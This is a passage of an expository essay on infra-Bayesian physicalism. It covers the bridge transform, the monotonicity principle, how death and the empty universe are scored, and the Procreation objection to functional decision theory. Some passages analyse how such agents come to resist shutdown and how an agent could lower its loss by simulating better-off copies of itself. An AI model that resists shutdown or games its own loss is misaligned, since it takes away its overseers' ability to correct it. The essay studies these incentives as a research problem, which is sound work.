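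The second condition is the most open to doubt. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later application of the theory, notes that allowing every rule s is concise but does not yet feel fully principled. Each γ is a list of outputs from separate programs, and an arbitrary rule can scramble the whole list at once. The results about quantum mechanics mostly need only that, for any two computational universes, some rule maps the first to the second, so they might still hold if the definition changed.

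### When the physical world depends on a program only in part

The lamp may also be an unreliable indicator of the output. Suppose it is lit with probability 0.7 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 1.

The second condition limits the weight that ω can give to triples in which the program doesn't run. These triples have α = {0, 1}, so they remain whichever output we put into them. If we set every output to 0, their weight is at most 0.7 on "lit" and 0.3 on "dark". If we set every output to 1, it is at most 0.2 on "lit" and 0.8 on "dark". Both pairs of limits apply, so the weight is at most 0.2 on "lit" and 0.3 on "dark", and the program fails to run with probability at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

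This number is the overlap between the two distributions. Kosoy and Appel write it as 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance,

d = ½ · Σ |P(x | output 0) − P(x | output 1)|,

and the sum runs over the physical states x. Here d = ½ · (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

| Probability of "lit" if the output is 0 | Probability of "lit" if the output is 1 | Highest probability that the program does not run |
|---|---|---|
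| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A simple mechanism would produce the probabilities in the middle row. A technician tosses a fair coin. On heads, she runs the program and lights the lamp only if the output is 0. On tails, she ignores the program and lights the lamp with probability 0.4. The lamp is lit with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it is 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that no mechanism can produce these two distributions while running the program less than half the time.

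A different technician could produce the same probabilities by running the program every time and then lighting the lamp with probability 0.7 or 0.2, depending on the output. Both technicians fit the hypothesis, so the probability that the program doesn't run could be anything from 0 to 0.5. A more detailed description might include the technician's notes, where she records the output whenever she runs the program. The second technician's notes would always differ between the two outputs, so the upper limit would fall from 0.5 to 0.

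For the same reason, the informative number is the highest probability that a universe does not run an agent with a given history. The highest probability that it does run the agent is always 1, because a more detailed description of the universe could always include such an agent, so *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* does not study that probability.

### Experienced histories

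To find itself in a universe, the agent applies these ideas to its own program, which takes a history of observations and actions as input and returns the next action. A history that ends in an action is an experienced history if it meets three requirements. First, all the computational universes in α must agree on what the program does at every step. Second, the actions in the history must be the ones the program returns. Third, if the agent used a computer during the history, the results it saw must agree with γ.

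With α = {10}, the agent in the two rooms experiences the histories "red room, right hand" and "green room, left hand". Neither continues the other, so the universe contains two copies of the agent. With α = {10, 11}, only "red room, right hand" remains, so there is one copy. With α = Γ, there are no copies. There are also none with α = {01, 10}, but that universe isn't empty, because the engineer's notebook still depends on the agent's code. A universe with no copies of the agent is therefore not necessarily empty, even when the agent's own responses are the only programs considered.

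Death can also be described in these terms. If the mining robot has an experienced history of two years and no experienced history that continues it, although the period under consideration is longer, then that copy of the robot has died. From then on, α contains computational universes in which the robot's next action differs, and nothing in the physical world determines which action it takes.

The theory counts copies only if their histories differ. Filan asks whether an agent should think itself ten times as likely to be in a universe with ten copies of it as in a universe with one. Kosoy answers that the number of identical copies isn't well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies of a program. It is less clear that there are two if the servers share a room, and even less clear if one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. Thicker wires shouldn't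 produce more copies. In the theory, adding a second server with the same input changes nothing, because the physical world already depended on the program's output.

A hypothesis usually doesn't fix the number of copies either. It can give some weight to pairs (γ, α) with no experienced history, some to pairs with one copy, and some to pairs with several.

### How the agent evaluates a policy

The agent begins with a list of hypotheses Θ₁, Θ₂, … and gives them prior probabilities ζ₁, ζ₂, …. It applies the bridge transform to each one separately and forgets the physical states. The loss of a policy π is

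L(π) = Σᵢ ζᵢ · max E_ω[L],

where each maximum is over the contributions ω in Br(Θᵢ) that give weight only to pairs (γ, α) compatible with π. The agent chooses the policy with the smallest L(π).

Averaging the hypotheses before the transform could destroy information. Suppose the lamp is lit only for output 0 under one hypothesis, and only for output 1 under another. The program certainly runs in both cases. But if we average the two hypotheses with equal weights and don't record which one is true, the lamp may be lit half the time for either output. It would then look as if the lamp didn't depend on the program.

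A hypothesis must also leave the agent's own actions open. If it specified with certainty that the agent raises its right hand, a policy of raising the left instead would be incompatible with the whole hypothesis. The hypothesis would contribute only missing probability to that policy, and the agent would learn nothing about what raising its left hand would lead to.

### Why the agent answers only for real memories

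The formula depends on what makes a pair (γ, α) compatible with a policy π. Under the obvious definition, the agent's program must follow π on every possible history, so the agent also has to choose on behalf of copies that someone has started with false memories.

Suppose the mining robot remembers testing the roof on Monday and Tuesday and finding it sound. On Wednesday it has to decide whether to go in. Someone could have run its program on the Wednesday input, with both tests already in its memory, without ever having run it on Monday or Tuesday. If the robot is responsible for that run as well, it has to allow for false memories whenever it uses what it has learned. Kosoy tells Filan that such an agent can't learn anything with certainty.

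Kosoy and Appel therefore require the program to follow π only on real memories. A memory is real if the universe also ran the program on every earlier part of it, and the program responded each time as the memory records. The robot's choice on Wednesday has to follow π only if the universe ran its program on the inputs from Monday and Tuesday and the program would have made those tests. A run on false memories may still occur, but the robot treats its output as an event outside its control. The same applies to histories in which its computer has returned wrong results.

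Sleep and general anaesthesia don't interrupt a real memory, because the program's input is a sequence of observations and actions that continues from the same point when the agent wakes up. It also doesn't matter whether the same hardware runs each step.

The authors call this definition tentative. They had proved only that compatibility with a policy does not depend on what the policy would do after histories it would never have produced, and had not yet proved any limit on the agent's losses. Kosoy sketches to Filan what such a limit might look like. If an experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in, and running it adds almost nothing to the agent's loss, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start.

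### Universes without a copy

If nothing in a universe depends on what the agent's program would do, the manifest facts include computational universes in which the program follows each possible policy. The second condition of the bridge transform lets the agent exchange one of these for another without losing weight. The universe is therefore compatible with every policy, and its loss cancels out when the agent compares policies, provided the loss doesn't depend on what a program that never runs would have done. A universe without a copy of the agent can still be incompatible with some policies. With α = {01, 10}, no copy exists, but the agent's program is certain to respond differently to the two rooms, so the universe is incompatible with a policy of raising the left hand in both.

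In this example, an agent in a red room considers three hypotheses. In the first, the universe contains no copy of the agent, and nothing depends on the agent's program. In the second, the universe contains one copy, and raising the left hand leads to a loss of 0.2 while raising the right hand leads to a loss of 0.6. In the third, the universe contains so much computation that it runs the program on every possible history.

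| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Loss if it raises its left hand | Loss if it raises its right hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One copy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Copies with every history | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The agent raises its left hand. If we change the loss of the universe without a copy from 0.9 to 0, the totals fall to 0.05 and 0.09, but their difference remains 0.04. That difference comes entirely from the universe with one copy, even though that hypothesis has the smallest prior probability. The universe with every history also has no effect on the choice, because everything happens there whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel note that such universes do matter under some losses, such as one that depends only on actions and never on observations, but they consider these losses contrived.

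The universe without a copy of the agent keeps its prior probability of 0.6 throughout. The agent's choice makes no difference in that universe, so it acts as if it had concluded that it exists and ruled that universe out. A hypothesis that explains how the agent came to exist therefore has more influence on its choices than an equally simple one that makes its existence unlikely.

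## Why did the original theory rank the empty universe last?

An agent can ignore universes without a copy of itself only if its choices don't affect them. A physicalist agent that can start, stop or prevent computations has to compare the empty universe, α = Γ, with universes that run some computation. Its designer can choose any loss function L(γ, α), including one that gives the empty universe a low loss, but with Kosoy and Appel's original bridge transform, the agent still acts as if no universe could be worse than the empty one.

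This is a case of the monotonicity principle, the requirement that running more computations never increases the loss. Since a larger set α means that fewer computations run, the principle can be written as

L(γ, α) ≤ L(γ, α′) whenever γ is in α and α is a subset of α′.

Kosoy tells Filan that this is "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". The agent's beliefs never rule out that a computation is running, and the agent plans for the worst case. The ranking follows from combining these two features, not from an opinion about what is good.

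### Beliefs that never rule a program out

The unplugged lamp showed that the liberal bridge transform never rules a program out, and Proposition 2.4 of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* extends this to weights. If the transform allows a contribution, it also allows any contribution made by moving any amount of the weight from a set α to a smaller set that still contains γ, with γ and the physical state unchanged. For the unplugged lamp, we can start with a weight of 1 on "the program doesn't run" and move 0.3 of it, or all of it, to "the program runs", so the agent's beliefs include every probability from 0 to 1 that the program runs.

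*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves that shrinking α can't turn a pass into a fail on the bridge transform's test. A smaller α contains fewer of the replacement outputs, so the test deletes at least as much weight as before. What remains is no larger than before, so a hypothesis that passed before still contains it.

The agent can never be certain that a program isn't running and can at most be completely uncertain about whether it is. As an extreme example, Kosoy tells Filan that, for all the agent knows, structures below the level of quantum fields encode large numbers of suffering humans.

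### How the worst case rewrites the loss

An infra-Bayesian agent resolves this uncertainty by assuming the worst. If it would rather a program didn't run, it assumes that the program runs, and nothing it does can rule that out.

Proposition 3.1 makes this exact. For any loss function L, define

L^max(γ, α) = max L(γ, β), over all sets β that contain γ and lie within α.

L^max is the highest loss under L among the universes that have the same outputs and run at least as many computations. It satisfies the monotonicity principle because, when α is larger, the maximum is taken over more sets. According to the proposition, beliefs of the kind described by Proposition 2.4 have the same worst-case expected loss under L^max as under L.

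L^max can't give a lower expected loss than L, because it is never below L. For the other half of the proof, we take the contribution with the highest expected L^max and move the weight on each pair (γ, α) to the subset β where L is highest. The agent's beliefs also include the resulting contribution, and its expected L equals the original's expected L^max. The worst case under L is therefore at least as bad as the worst case under L^max.

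If a designer chooses a loss function that breaks the monotonicity principle, the agent behaves as if its loss were L^max. Kosoy and Appel conclude that one might as well require the loss to be monotone from the start.

### The red room and the green room

Kosoy illustrates the principle with the red and green rooms. A selfish agent cares about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory, so it can't experience going from one to the other. As before, Red and Green are its program run on each room. The principle imposes four inequalities:

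- L(neither runs) ≥ L(only Red runs)
- L(neither runs) ≥ L(only Green runs)
- L(only Red runs) ≥ L(both run)
- L(only Green runs) ≥ L(both run)

The universe that runs neither program must have the highest loss, or tie for it, and the universe that runs both must have the lowest. The inequalities don't determine how "only Red" compares with "only Green", so the agent may find a red room far worse than a green one.

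Now suppose the designer thinks the red room is miserable and the green room is pleasant. She gives "neither" a loss of 0.5, "only Red" 0.9, "only Green" 0.1 and "both" 0.6. These numbers break two of the inequalities, because "neither" has a lower loss than "only Red" and "only Green" has a lower loss than "both".

| Programs that must run | Universes the agent can't rule out | Designer's loss | Loss the agent acts on |
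|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | all four | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red | only Red, both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green | only Green, both | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Both | both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If nothing shows that either program runs, all four universes remain possible, and the worst of them has a loss of 0.9. If Green must run, Red may be running too, so the agent has to assume a loss of 0.6 instead of 0.1. Like Kosoy's example, the table leaves out universes such as the one with the engineer's notebook, which depends only on a relation between the two outputs. Including them could raise the empty universe's number above 0.9, but it wouldn't change the other three numbers.

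We can give the same losses to a caretaker, a physicalist agent outside the rooms that wants what the designer wants for whoever is inside. Only the red room is in use, and the caretaker can shut the building down, which adds 0.01 to the loss. By the designer's numbers, shutting it down would reduce the loss from 0.9 to 0.51. But the caretaker calculates a loss of 0.91 for shutting down, so it leaves the red room running.

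Suppose instead that the building is dark and the caretaker can open both rooms at once. The designer would rather it didn't, since her loss would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The caretaker's loss would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, so it would accept a further loss of almost 0.3 to open them. The caretaker now prefers the opposite of what the designer prefers, rather than just being indifferent where she has a preference.

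### Knowledge, not wishes

The caretaker dislikes the red room. Its loss function still contains the designer's 0.5 and 0.9, and it would shut the building down if doing so would make it certain that neither program was running. It leaves the room open because, even after a shutdown, Red might still be running below the level of detail at which the caretaker describes the world.

The designer also can't fix this by making the red room's loss larger, because the loss that the agent acts on for the empty universe rises with it. If she raises the red room's loss from 0.9 to 0.99, the loss the agent acts on for the empty universe also rises to 0.99.

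The unreliable lamp shows how this works with probabilities. Its light depended on the program's output just enough to establish that the program ran with a probability of at least 0.5. Suppose the universe has a loss of 0.5 if the program doesn't run. If the program is pleasant and lowers the loss to 0.1, the worst case is that it runs with a probability of only 0.5, and the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. The expected loss would be 0.5 with an unplugged lamp and 0.1 with a perfectly reliable one, so the agent has a reason to make pleasant programs more certain to run. If the program is miserable and raises the loss to 0.9, the worst case is that it always runs. The expected loss is then 0.9 with all three lamps, so the agent gains nothing by making the program less likely to run.

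The derivation requires both that the agent plan for the worst case and that it be unable to rule programs out. If it had the same beliefs but planned for the best case, it would assign the dark building a loss of 0.1, because only Green might be running, and the empty universe would tie for first place. If it planned for the worst case but could rule programs out, it would keep the designer's 0.5.

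Before the agent restricts its beliefs to a particular policy, the empty universe has a loss at least as high as that of any other universe, even though the principle compares only universes with the same outputs γ. A designer could give the empty universe a lower loss under one assignment of outputs than a bad universe has under another. But no physical fact in an empty universe distinguishes one assignment from another. If the bridge transform allows an empty universe with outputs 10, it also allows one with outputs 01, and the agent plans for whichever has the higher loss.

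### Worlds, copies and shutdown

For an agent that obeys the principle, replacing a world with an empty universe can't reduce the loss, however much misery the world contains. Filan raises this with Kosoy using the example of two programs, one a happy man enjoying his life and the other an unfortunate person who wishes he didn't exist. He suggests that the agent must either prefer that both run or prefer that neither does. But the principle only forbids the agent from preferring that a program not run, so it may want the happy man's program to run and be indifferent to the other.

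The caretaker can still choose between the rooms. If it has enough power for only one, it opens the green room, which has a loss of 0.6, rather than the red room, which has a loss of 0.9. Misery therefore counts against an option when it takes the place of something better, but not when the alternative is nothing.

Adding a world that has no contact with the existing one also never increases the loss, because the universe still runs everything it ran before, and more. Kosoy and Appel describe a case where this could matter. An AI system seeking a compromise between several users might create a separate world for each of them. Alice's world might contain atrocities that Bob would very much want to prevent. The AI system would count Bob's world in the plan's favour without counting the atrocities in Alice's world against it.

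For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is a universe that never runs its program, and adding copies with different histories can't make the outcome worse, whatever those copies experience. Kosoy and Appel point out that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. A mining robot that stays on has every experience it would have had if switched off, plus later ones that can only reduce its loss or leave it unchanged. If they reduce it, the robot has a reason to resist being switched off.

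AIXI's designer could make death the best outcome by choosing negative rewards, but the designer of a physicalist agent can't do the same by moving the zero point. If she subtracts 1 from every loss in the table, the numbers the agent acts on also fall by 1, and the empty universe still has the highest loss in the range.

A non-selfish agent need not mind its own death. The agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life may let itself be destroyed if the universe keeps computing grids full of gliders. Its worst outcome is a universe that computes no such grids. For non-selfish agents, Kosoy and Appel replace "death" with the destruction of everything that matters to the agent, and "copies of the agent" with copies of the part of the world it cares about.

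### Why more information should only narrow beliefs

Kosoy and Appel call these consequences odd, but they accepted them because the feature of the bridge transform that produces them also gives it a property they wanted. When an agent learns more, it should be able to rule out possibilities but never have to readmit one it had ruled out.

An agent can learn more in two ways. It may become less uncertain while describing the world in the same terms. Proposition 2.9 covers this case:

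if Θ₁ ⊆ Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) ⊆ Br(Θ₂).

The bridge transform admits a contribution if what remains after each replacement of outputs lies in the hypothesis. Anything in the smaller hypothesis Θ₁ is also in the larger Θ₂, so every contribution admitted under Θ₁ is also admitted under Θ₂.

The agent may also start to describe the world in finer detail, for example in terms of atoms instead of tables and lamps. Let *t* be the function that takes each detailed state to the coarse state it belongs to, so that "lamp dark, wire live" becomes "lamp dark". If Θ is the detailed hypothesis, then according to Proposition 2.10,

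t(Br(Θ)) ⊆ Br(t(Θ)).

On the left, we use the detailed description to find out which programs run, and then discard the detail. On the right, we discard the detail first. Every possibility on the left is also on the right. Replacing the outputs doesn't affect the physical state, so a contribution that passes the test with the detail still passes after we discard it.

Some details add no information about which programs run. For example, the glow that the lamp casts on the wall adds none if it depends on the program only through the lamp (Proposition 2.11). The wire behind the dark lamp can add information because it depends on the program in a way that the lamp doesn't.

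The wire also shows why a transform with this property can't rule programs out. If the agent had ruled out the program because the lamp was dark, adding the wire to the description would force the agent to consider the program possible again. One could add such a wire to any description, for any program, so the transform has to allow from the start that the program might be running.

*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives a minimal example of a transform without the property. There are two computational universes, 1 and 2, and only one physical state. An agent that knows nothing about either applies the conservative (2025) bridge transform and concludes with confidence that physics and computation have no connection, so nothing runs. It then learns that universe 1 is correct. Its new beliefs are a subset of its old ones, but when it applies the same transform again, it concludes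 that the distinction between 1 and 2 is manifest, which it had ruled out. With the liberal version, the agent would have kept both possibilities open at the start.

Refinement matters for decisions because an infra-Bayesian agent's expected loss is a worst case, and therefore a ceiling. Kosoy explains to Filan that the agent will do at least as well as it calculated if the true environment is anywhere in its set of distributions. When beliefs narrow, the maximum covers fewer contributions, so the ceiling can fall but not rise. In the dark building, the caretaker begins with a ceiling of 0.9. If the caretaker finds a wire that depends on Green's output, the ceiling drops to 0.6, and if the wire depends on Red's, it stays at 0.9. A caretaker that took the darkness as proof that nothing was running would have started at 0.5, and finding the wire that depends on Red's output would have raised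 its loss to 0.9.

Kosoy also describes the agent as always looking for refinements to test, since a more detailed description may help it reduce its loss. If a refinement could raise the ceiling on loss, a coarse hypothesis would guarantee nothing. This is a good reason to want refinements never to raise the ceiling, but it doesn't prove that an agent needs this property to learn.

### Does the principle depend on physicalism?

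*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the problem extends beyond the theory of physicalist agents. The essay imagines an infra-Bayesian agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has no information about, such as the inside of quarks. It therefore assumes that quarks already contain a vast number of copies of this person undergoing the same torture, and no copies of the child with the ice cream, since those would make the world better.

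The essay's argument also depends on the premise that the badness of torturing *n* perfect copies of a person grows more slowly than *n*. If it grows with the square root of *n*, the first victim adds 1 to the loss. When a trillion copies already exist, one more adds √(10¹² + 1) − √10¹², or about 0.0000005. The ice cream is worth more than that, so the agent accepts the offer. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an additional identical copy adds exactly 0.

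A very large universe would not lead to this conclusion by itself. According to the essay, someone who thinks the universe contains many tortures and many ice creams has no reason to expect more copies of one than of the other, and would still refuse to torture the person. The asymmetry comes from assuming the worst. If badness grew in direct proportion to the number of copies, the new victim would add a full 1 however many others there were, and the agent would refuse. The essay mentions this solution but notes that it would require reworking infra-Bayesian physicalism. It describes the existence of the problem as a serious weakness of infra-Bayesianism in any case.

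Kosoy, who evidently wrote the first reply to the essay, objects that planning for the worst leads to the monotonicity principle only if the agent's hypotheses allow that anything might be simulated somewhere. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can rule things out, as the one about the even-numbered bits does. If a hypothesis ruled out tortures inside quarks, the agent would refuse the offer. Infra-Bayesian physicalism leaves the possibility open because of how hypotheses then behave under refinement. Kosoy conjectures that this behaviour is important for learning, but says nobody yet knows whether it is necessary.

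## Is the empty universe the same outcome as death?

The monotonicity principle ranks the empty universe last or tied for last, but it doesn't determine how much better death is. For selfish agents, Kosoy and Appel propose a formula that assigns a loss to every death. It gives some early deaths a lower loss than some complete lives, and it is undefined for a universe that never runs the agent.

### The best history and its worst continuation

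The formula is Definition 3.1 of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. It builds on an ordinary Cartesian loss L(d), which the designer assigns to every complete life d. A complete life is a sequence of actions and observations that lasts until the end of the period under consideration. The loss of a universe is then

L(γ, α) = min over h in X of [max L(d) over every d that begins with h],

where X is the set of experienced histories, the ones on which the universe really runs the agent's program. To use the formula, we take each experienced history, find the worst complete life that begins with it, and keep the smallest of these numbers.

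Suppose an agent acts three times and receives an observation after each of its first two actions. Each observation is good (g) or bad (b), and the loss depends only on the observations. The designer assigns a loss of 0 to gg, 0.4 to gb, 0.5 to bg and 1 to bb.

| What the universe runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| One copy that lives through gg | 0 |
| One copy that lives through gb | 0.4 |
| One copy that lives through bg | 0.5 |
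| One copy that lives through bb | 1 |
| One copy that dies after acting on a first g | 0.4 |
| One copy that dies after acting on a first b | 1 |
| One copy that acts once and dies before any observation | 1 |
| One copy that lives through gg and one that lives through bb | 0 |
| One copy that dies after acting on a first g and one that lives through bg | 0.4 |

An agent that dies after acting on a first g could have gone on to gg or gb. The worse of these is gb, so this death has a loss of 0.4. After a first b, the worst continuation is bb, so death has a loss of 1.

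In the discussion beneath the essay, Kosoy describes death as the worst outcome for a selfish agent that obeys the monotonicity principle. Under Definition 3.1, this is true only among lives that begin the same way. Death after a first g is no better than gb, but it is better than the complete life bg. The principle permits this because one universe runs the agent's response to a first g and the other runs its response to a first b, so neither runs everything that the other runs.

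The difference can affect a choice. Suppose that, before it has seen anything, the agent must choose between a route that leads to b and then g, and a route that leads to g and then to its destruction. It chooses the second, which has a loss of 0.4 instead of 0.5. But once it has acted on its first observation, it never gains by dying, because death has the same loss as the worst continuation. After a first b, even a 1 per cent chance of a g gives it a reason to go on, because that chance lowers its expected loss from 1 to 0.995.

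If single complete lives keep the designer's numbers, the formula gives these deaths the lowest loss that the principle allows. A universe in which the agent lives through gb runs everything that runs in a universe where it dies after the first g, plus one more response. Death after the first g therefore needs a loss of at least 0.4. A designer who considers this death worse could give it 0.9 without breaking the principle, but not 0.3.

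Wyeth and Hutter's agent and Kosoy and Appel's agent both assign the end of their history the loss of the worst way it could have continued, but for different reasons. Wyeth and Hutter's agent interprets missing probability as ignorance about how the history continues, so it assumes the worst. Kosoy and Appel's agent assigns this loss even if it is certain that the history doesn't continue.

An observation counts only once the universe depends on the agent's response to it. If a rock crushes the robot after its camera has registered a g but before its program has processed the image, the experienced history ends with the previous action. The loss is then 1 instead of 0.4, so a fraction of a second in the rock's timing can change the loss by more than the difference between gb and bg.

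Kosoy and Appel check their formula against the Cartesian theory. They prove in Corollary 4.3 that every policy has the same expected loss under both if the environment is an ordinary Cartesian one and nothing in it can simulate the agent on histories the agent doesn't live through. But every life in such an environment lasts until the end of the period, so the check supports the losses assigned to complete lives without testing those assigned to death.

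### Only the best-off copy counts

If the universe runs copies with different histories, the formula takes the minimum, so only the copy with the lowest loss counts. A universe where one copy lives through gg and another through bb has a loss of 0, the same as if the bb copy didn't exist.

Kosoy acknowledges in the discussion that a designer could choose another rule, such as adding up a benefit for each program that runs, and that the minimum merely seemed less extreme. Any rule that obeys the monotonicity principle is acceptable. The principle excludes averaging over the copies, a rule many people would find natural. A universe that runs only gg has a loss of 0, and adding a copy that lives through bb would raise the average to 0.5, even though the universe would then run more computations.

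The rule also lets an unlucky agent easily lower its loss by simulating itself. Suppose it is living through bb and has a computer. It can run its own program from the start and feed it two g's in a row. The simulated copy's memories count as real, so the loss falls to 0. Kosoy and Appel accept that an agent which simulates itself should expect to experience the simulations, but they don't discuss using simulations to lower the loss. This has the same effect as Ring and Orseau's delusion box, except that the agent's own observations remain as bad as before.

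A predictor might also simulate the agent, as in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the simulations wouldn't matter if the predictor stopped all of them early, because they would then correspond to copies that aren't the best-off. Their argument works only if every stopped simulation could still have turned out badly enough. In the last row of the table, the copy that stops after a first g determines the loss, even though the other copy lives to the end.

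A death in one place may also not count as death if the agent continues elsewhere. If the robot dies after acting on a first b, but someone restores a backup of it elsewhere and shows it a g, the universe contains the experienced history bg, so the loss is 0.5 instead of 1.

### A minimum over nothing

In a universe that never runs the agent's program, X is empty, so the formula has no numbers to take the minimum of. Kosoy and Appel's essay gives no value for this case. In the discussion, Kosoy calls the total destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome but doesn't give it a number. We need a value before we can compare the empty universe with death.

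Mathematicians often define the minimum over an empty set as infinity. Here the minimum is of losses, so this convention would make never existing infinitely bad. In the Nirvana trick, it made an impossible event infinitely good because the minimum was of utilities. But the theory requires every loss to be finite, and an infinite loss for never existing would disable the agent, as an infinite loss for death does. If the agent gave any probability to a universe that contained no copy of it, all its options could have the same infinite expected loss.

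A more natural convention is to use the worst loss, which is 1 in the table. We can get this number by adding a blank history to X in every universe. The blank history contains no actions or observations, so every complete life begins with it, and its worst continuation is bb. Adding it doesn't change the loss of any universe that runs the agent, because no experienced history has a number above 1.

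The monotonicity principle requires the empty universe to have a loss of at least 1 and sets no upper limit. A loss of 0.3 would break the principle, because a universe that runs only a copy living through bb has a loss of 1, although it runs more than the empty one. With the original bridge transform, the agent would act as if the empty universe's loss were 1 anyway, because it can't rule out that such a copy is running somewhere. A loss of 5 would satisfy the principle. It wouldn't change any choice between universes with copies, but it would give the agent a much stronger reason to make sure that it exists.

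With a loss of 1, the empty universe is as bad as death after a first b or death before any observation, and worse than death after a first g. A selfish agent can therefore assign death and the empty universe the same loss in some cases, but a designer who always used one number for both would ignore the value of everything the agent had experienced before it died.

### An agent that wants gliders

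Kosoy and Appel's formula for goals outside the agent doesn't have this gap. Definition 3.3 applies to cellular automata, such as Conway's Game of Life, in which a fixed rule determines how the cells of a grid change. Instead of experienced histories, it uses finite regions of the grid, each covering certain cells at certain times. A region counts if it meets two conditions:

1. It includes all the earlier cells on which its later cells depend.
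2. The states of the later cells are the ones that the rule produces in every computational universe in α.

As before, we find the worst way of filling in the rest of the grid for each region, and keep the smallest number.

The definition allows a region with no cells. This region automatically meets both conditions in every universe, so there is always something to take the minimum over. It leaves the whole grid to fill in, and the worst way to do that is the worst grid of all. Including the empty region is the same as adding a blank history, which makes the worst loss a reasonable choice for selfish agents too.

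Suppose an agent has a loss of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of gliders that appear after the starting pattern. If the universe applies the rule to a region in which three gliders appear, the loss is 1/4, because the worst way of filling in the rest adds no more gliders. If it never applies the rule, the loss is 1.

The words "after the starting pattern" are necessary. Both conditions apply only to cells after the starting pattern, so a region of only starting cells always counts, whatever its pattern. If the designer also counted gliders in the starting pattern, we could choose a region with a million of them, and even the empty universe would have a loss close to 0.

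The table compares this agent with a selfish robot that has the losses from the first table. Both evaluate the same four universes.

| Universe | Selfish robot's loss | Glider agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The robot lives through gg, and there are no gliders | 0 | 1 |
| The robot dies after acting on a first g, and there are three gliders | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| The robot never runs, and there are three gliders | 1 | 0.25 |
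| Nothing runs | 1 | 1 |

The robot gives the last two universes the same loss, as any selfish agent must. The glider agent must give them different losses, because only one contains what it wants. If the glider agent is the program running in the robot, it has no reason to assign different losses to its death and to never having existed, provided the gliders are the same in both cases.

If a designer gives the glider agent the same loss of 1 in every universe where its program no longer runs, the agent will refuse to sacrifice itself for the gliders and will try as hard to prevent its own shutdown as to prevent the end of every glider. AIXI has this fault by construction, because it must assign the same loss to the end of its percepts and the end of the world. A designer can avoid this fault in a physicalist agent by treating the agent's absence and the empty universe as separate outcomes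 whenever the loss depends on anything besides the agent's own histories.

### Choosing whether to have existed

If the agent's choice can't affect whether it exists, the loss for never existing cancels when the agent compares its options. Decision theorists disagree about whether this condition holds for every agent that is already deliberating. The dispute is about functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed as a rival to causal decision theory. An agent using causal decision theory considers what would happen if it took a certain option, while an agent using functional decision theory considers what would happen if the theory itself recommended that option. A different recommendation could also change what other followers of the theory do, including those who lived earlier.

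In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the theory with a case called Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man wouldn't exist. He values existing highly, even in misery, so the theory recommends that he have children. He then leads a much worse life than a follower of causal decision theory would.

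The argument depends on the loss for never existing, which we can call N. Let a miserable life have a loss of 0.7 and a good life 0.1, and suppose that if the theory recommends refusing, there is a 0.9 chance that the man never exists. Having children then has a loss of 0.7, and refusing has an expected loss of

0.9 × N + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9N + 0.01.

Refusing is better if N is below 0.69/0.9, or about 0.77.

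| Loss for never existing (N) | Expected loss of refusing | Loss of having children | Functional decision theory recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.7 | refusing |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.7 | refusing |
| 0.75 | 0.685 | 0.7 | refusing |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.7 | having children |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.7 | having children |

Causal decision theory recommends refusing in every row because the man already exists and refusing gives him a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.7, regardless of N.

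In the third row the man prefers a miserable life to never existing, but functional decision theory still recommends refusing, because the 10 per cent chance of a good life makes up for the difference. The word "highly" in Schwarz's description is therefore essential. The strength of the connection with his father matters too. If never existing has a loss of 1, the theory recommends having children only if the chance that refusing would have prevented the man's existence is above 2/3.

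### Replies to Procreation

Heighn's *Defending Functional Decision Theory* accepts that the theory recommends having children but denies that this counts against the theory. In its example, a life without children is worth $1,000,000 and a life with them $100,000. The man exists with probability 0.99 if the theory recommends having children and 0.01 if it doesn't. Having children is then worth $99,000 and refusing $10,000. The calculation omits the cases in which the man never exists, which implicitly values them at $0. If never existing were worth more than about $90,800, refusing would have the higher expected value. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* writes that a trivial calculation shows that winning agents procreate, but this calculation also needs a value for never existing.

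Heighn mainly objects that Schwarz gives the two theories different problems. The father follows functional decision theory in both, so a son who follows causal decision theory exists whatever he decides. In a version that Heighn considers fairer, the father used the same decision procedure as the son. Sons who follow causal decision theory would then refuse, and so would their fathers, so most of these sons would never exist. Heighn concludes that functional decision theory beats causal decision theory here. With the losses in the table, this is true only if N is above 0.77. Below 0.77, both theories recommend refusing and do equally well.

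A commenter on Schwarz's post asks why the father had children if they made him miserable. Presumably he reasoned that otherwise his own father would have had none, and so on back through the family. The first ancestor had no such reason and would have refused, so a family in which everyone faced this choice and followed the theory could never have begun. Another commenter says the father's existence didn't depend on his choice in the way that the son's does. Schwarz answers that the son only needs reason to believe his father faced the same choice, even if the father didn't.

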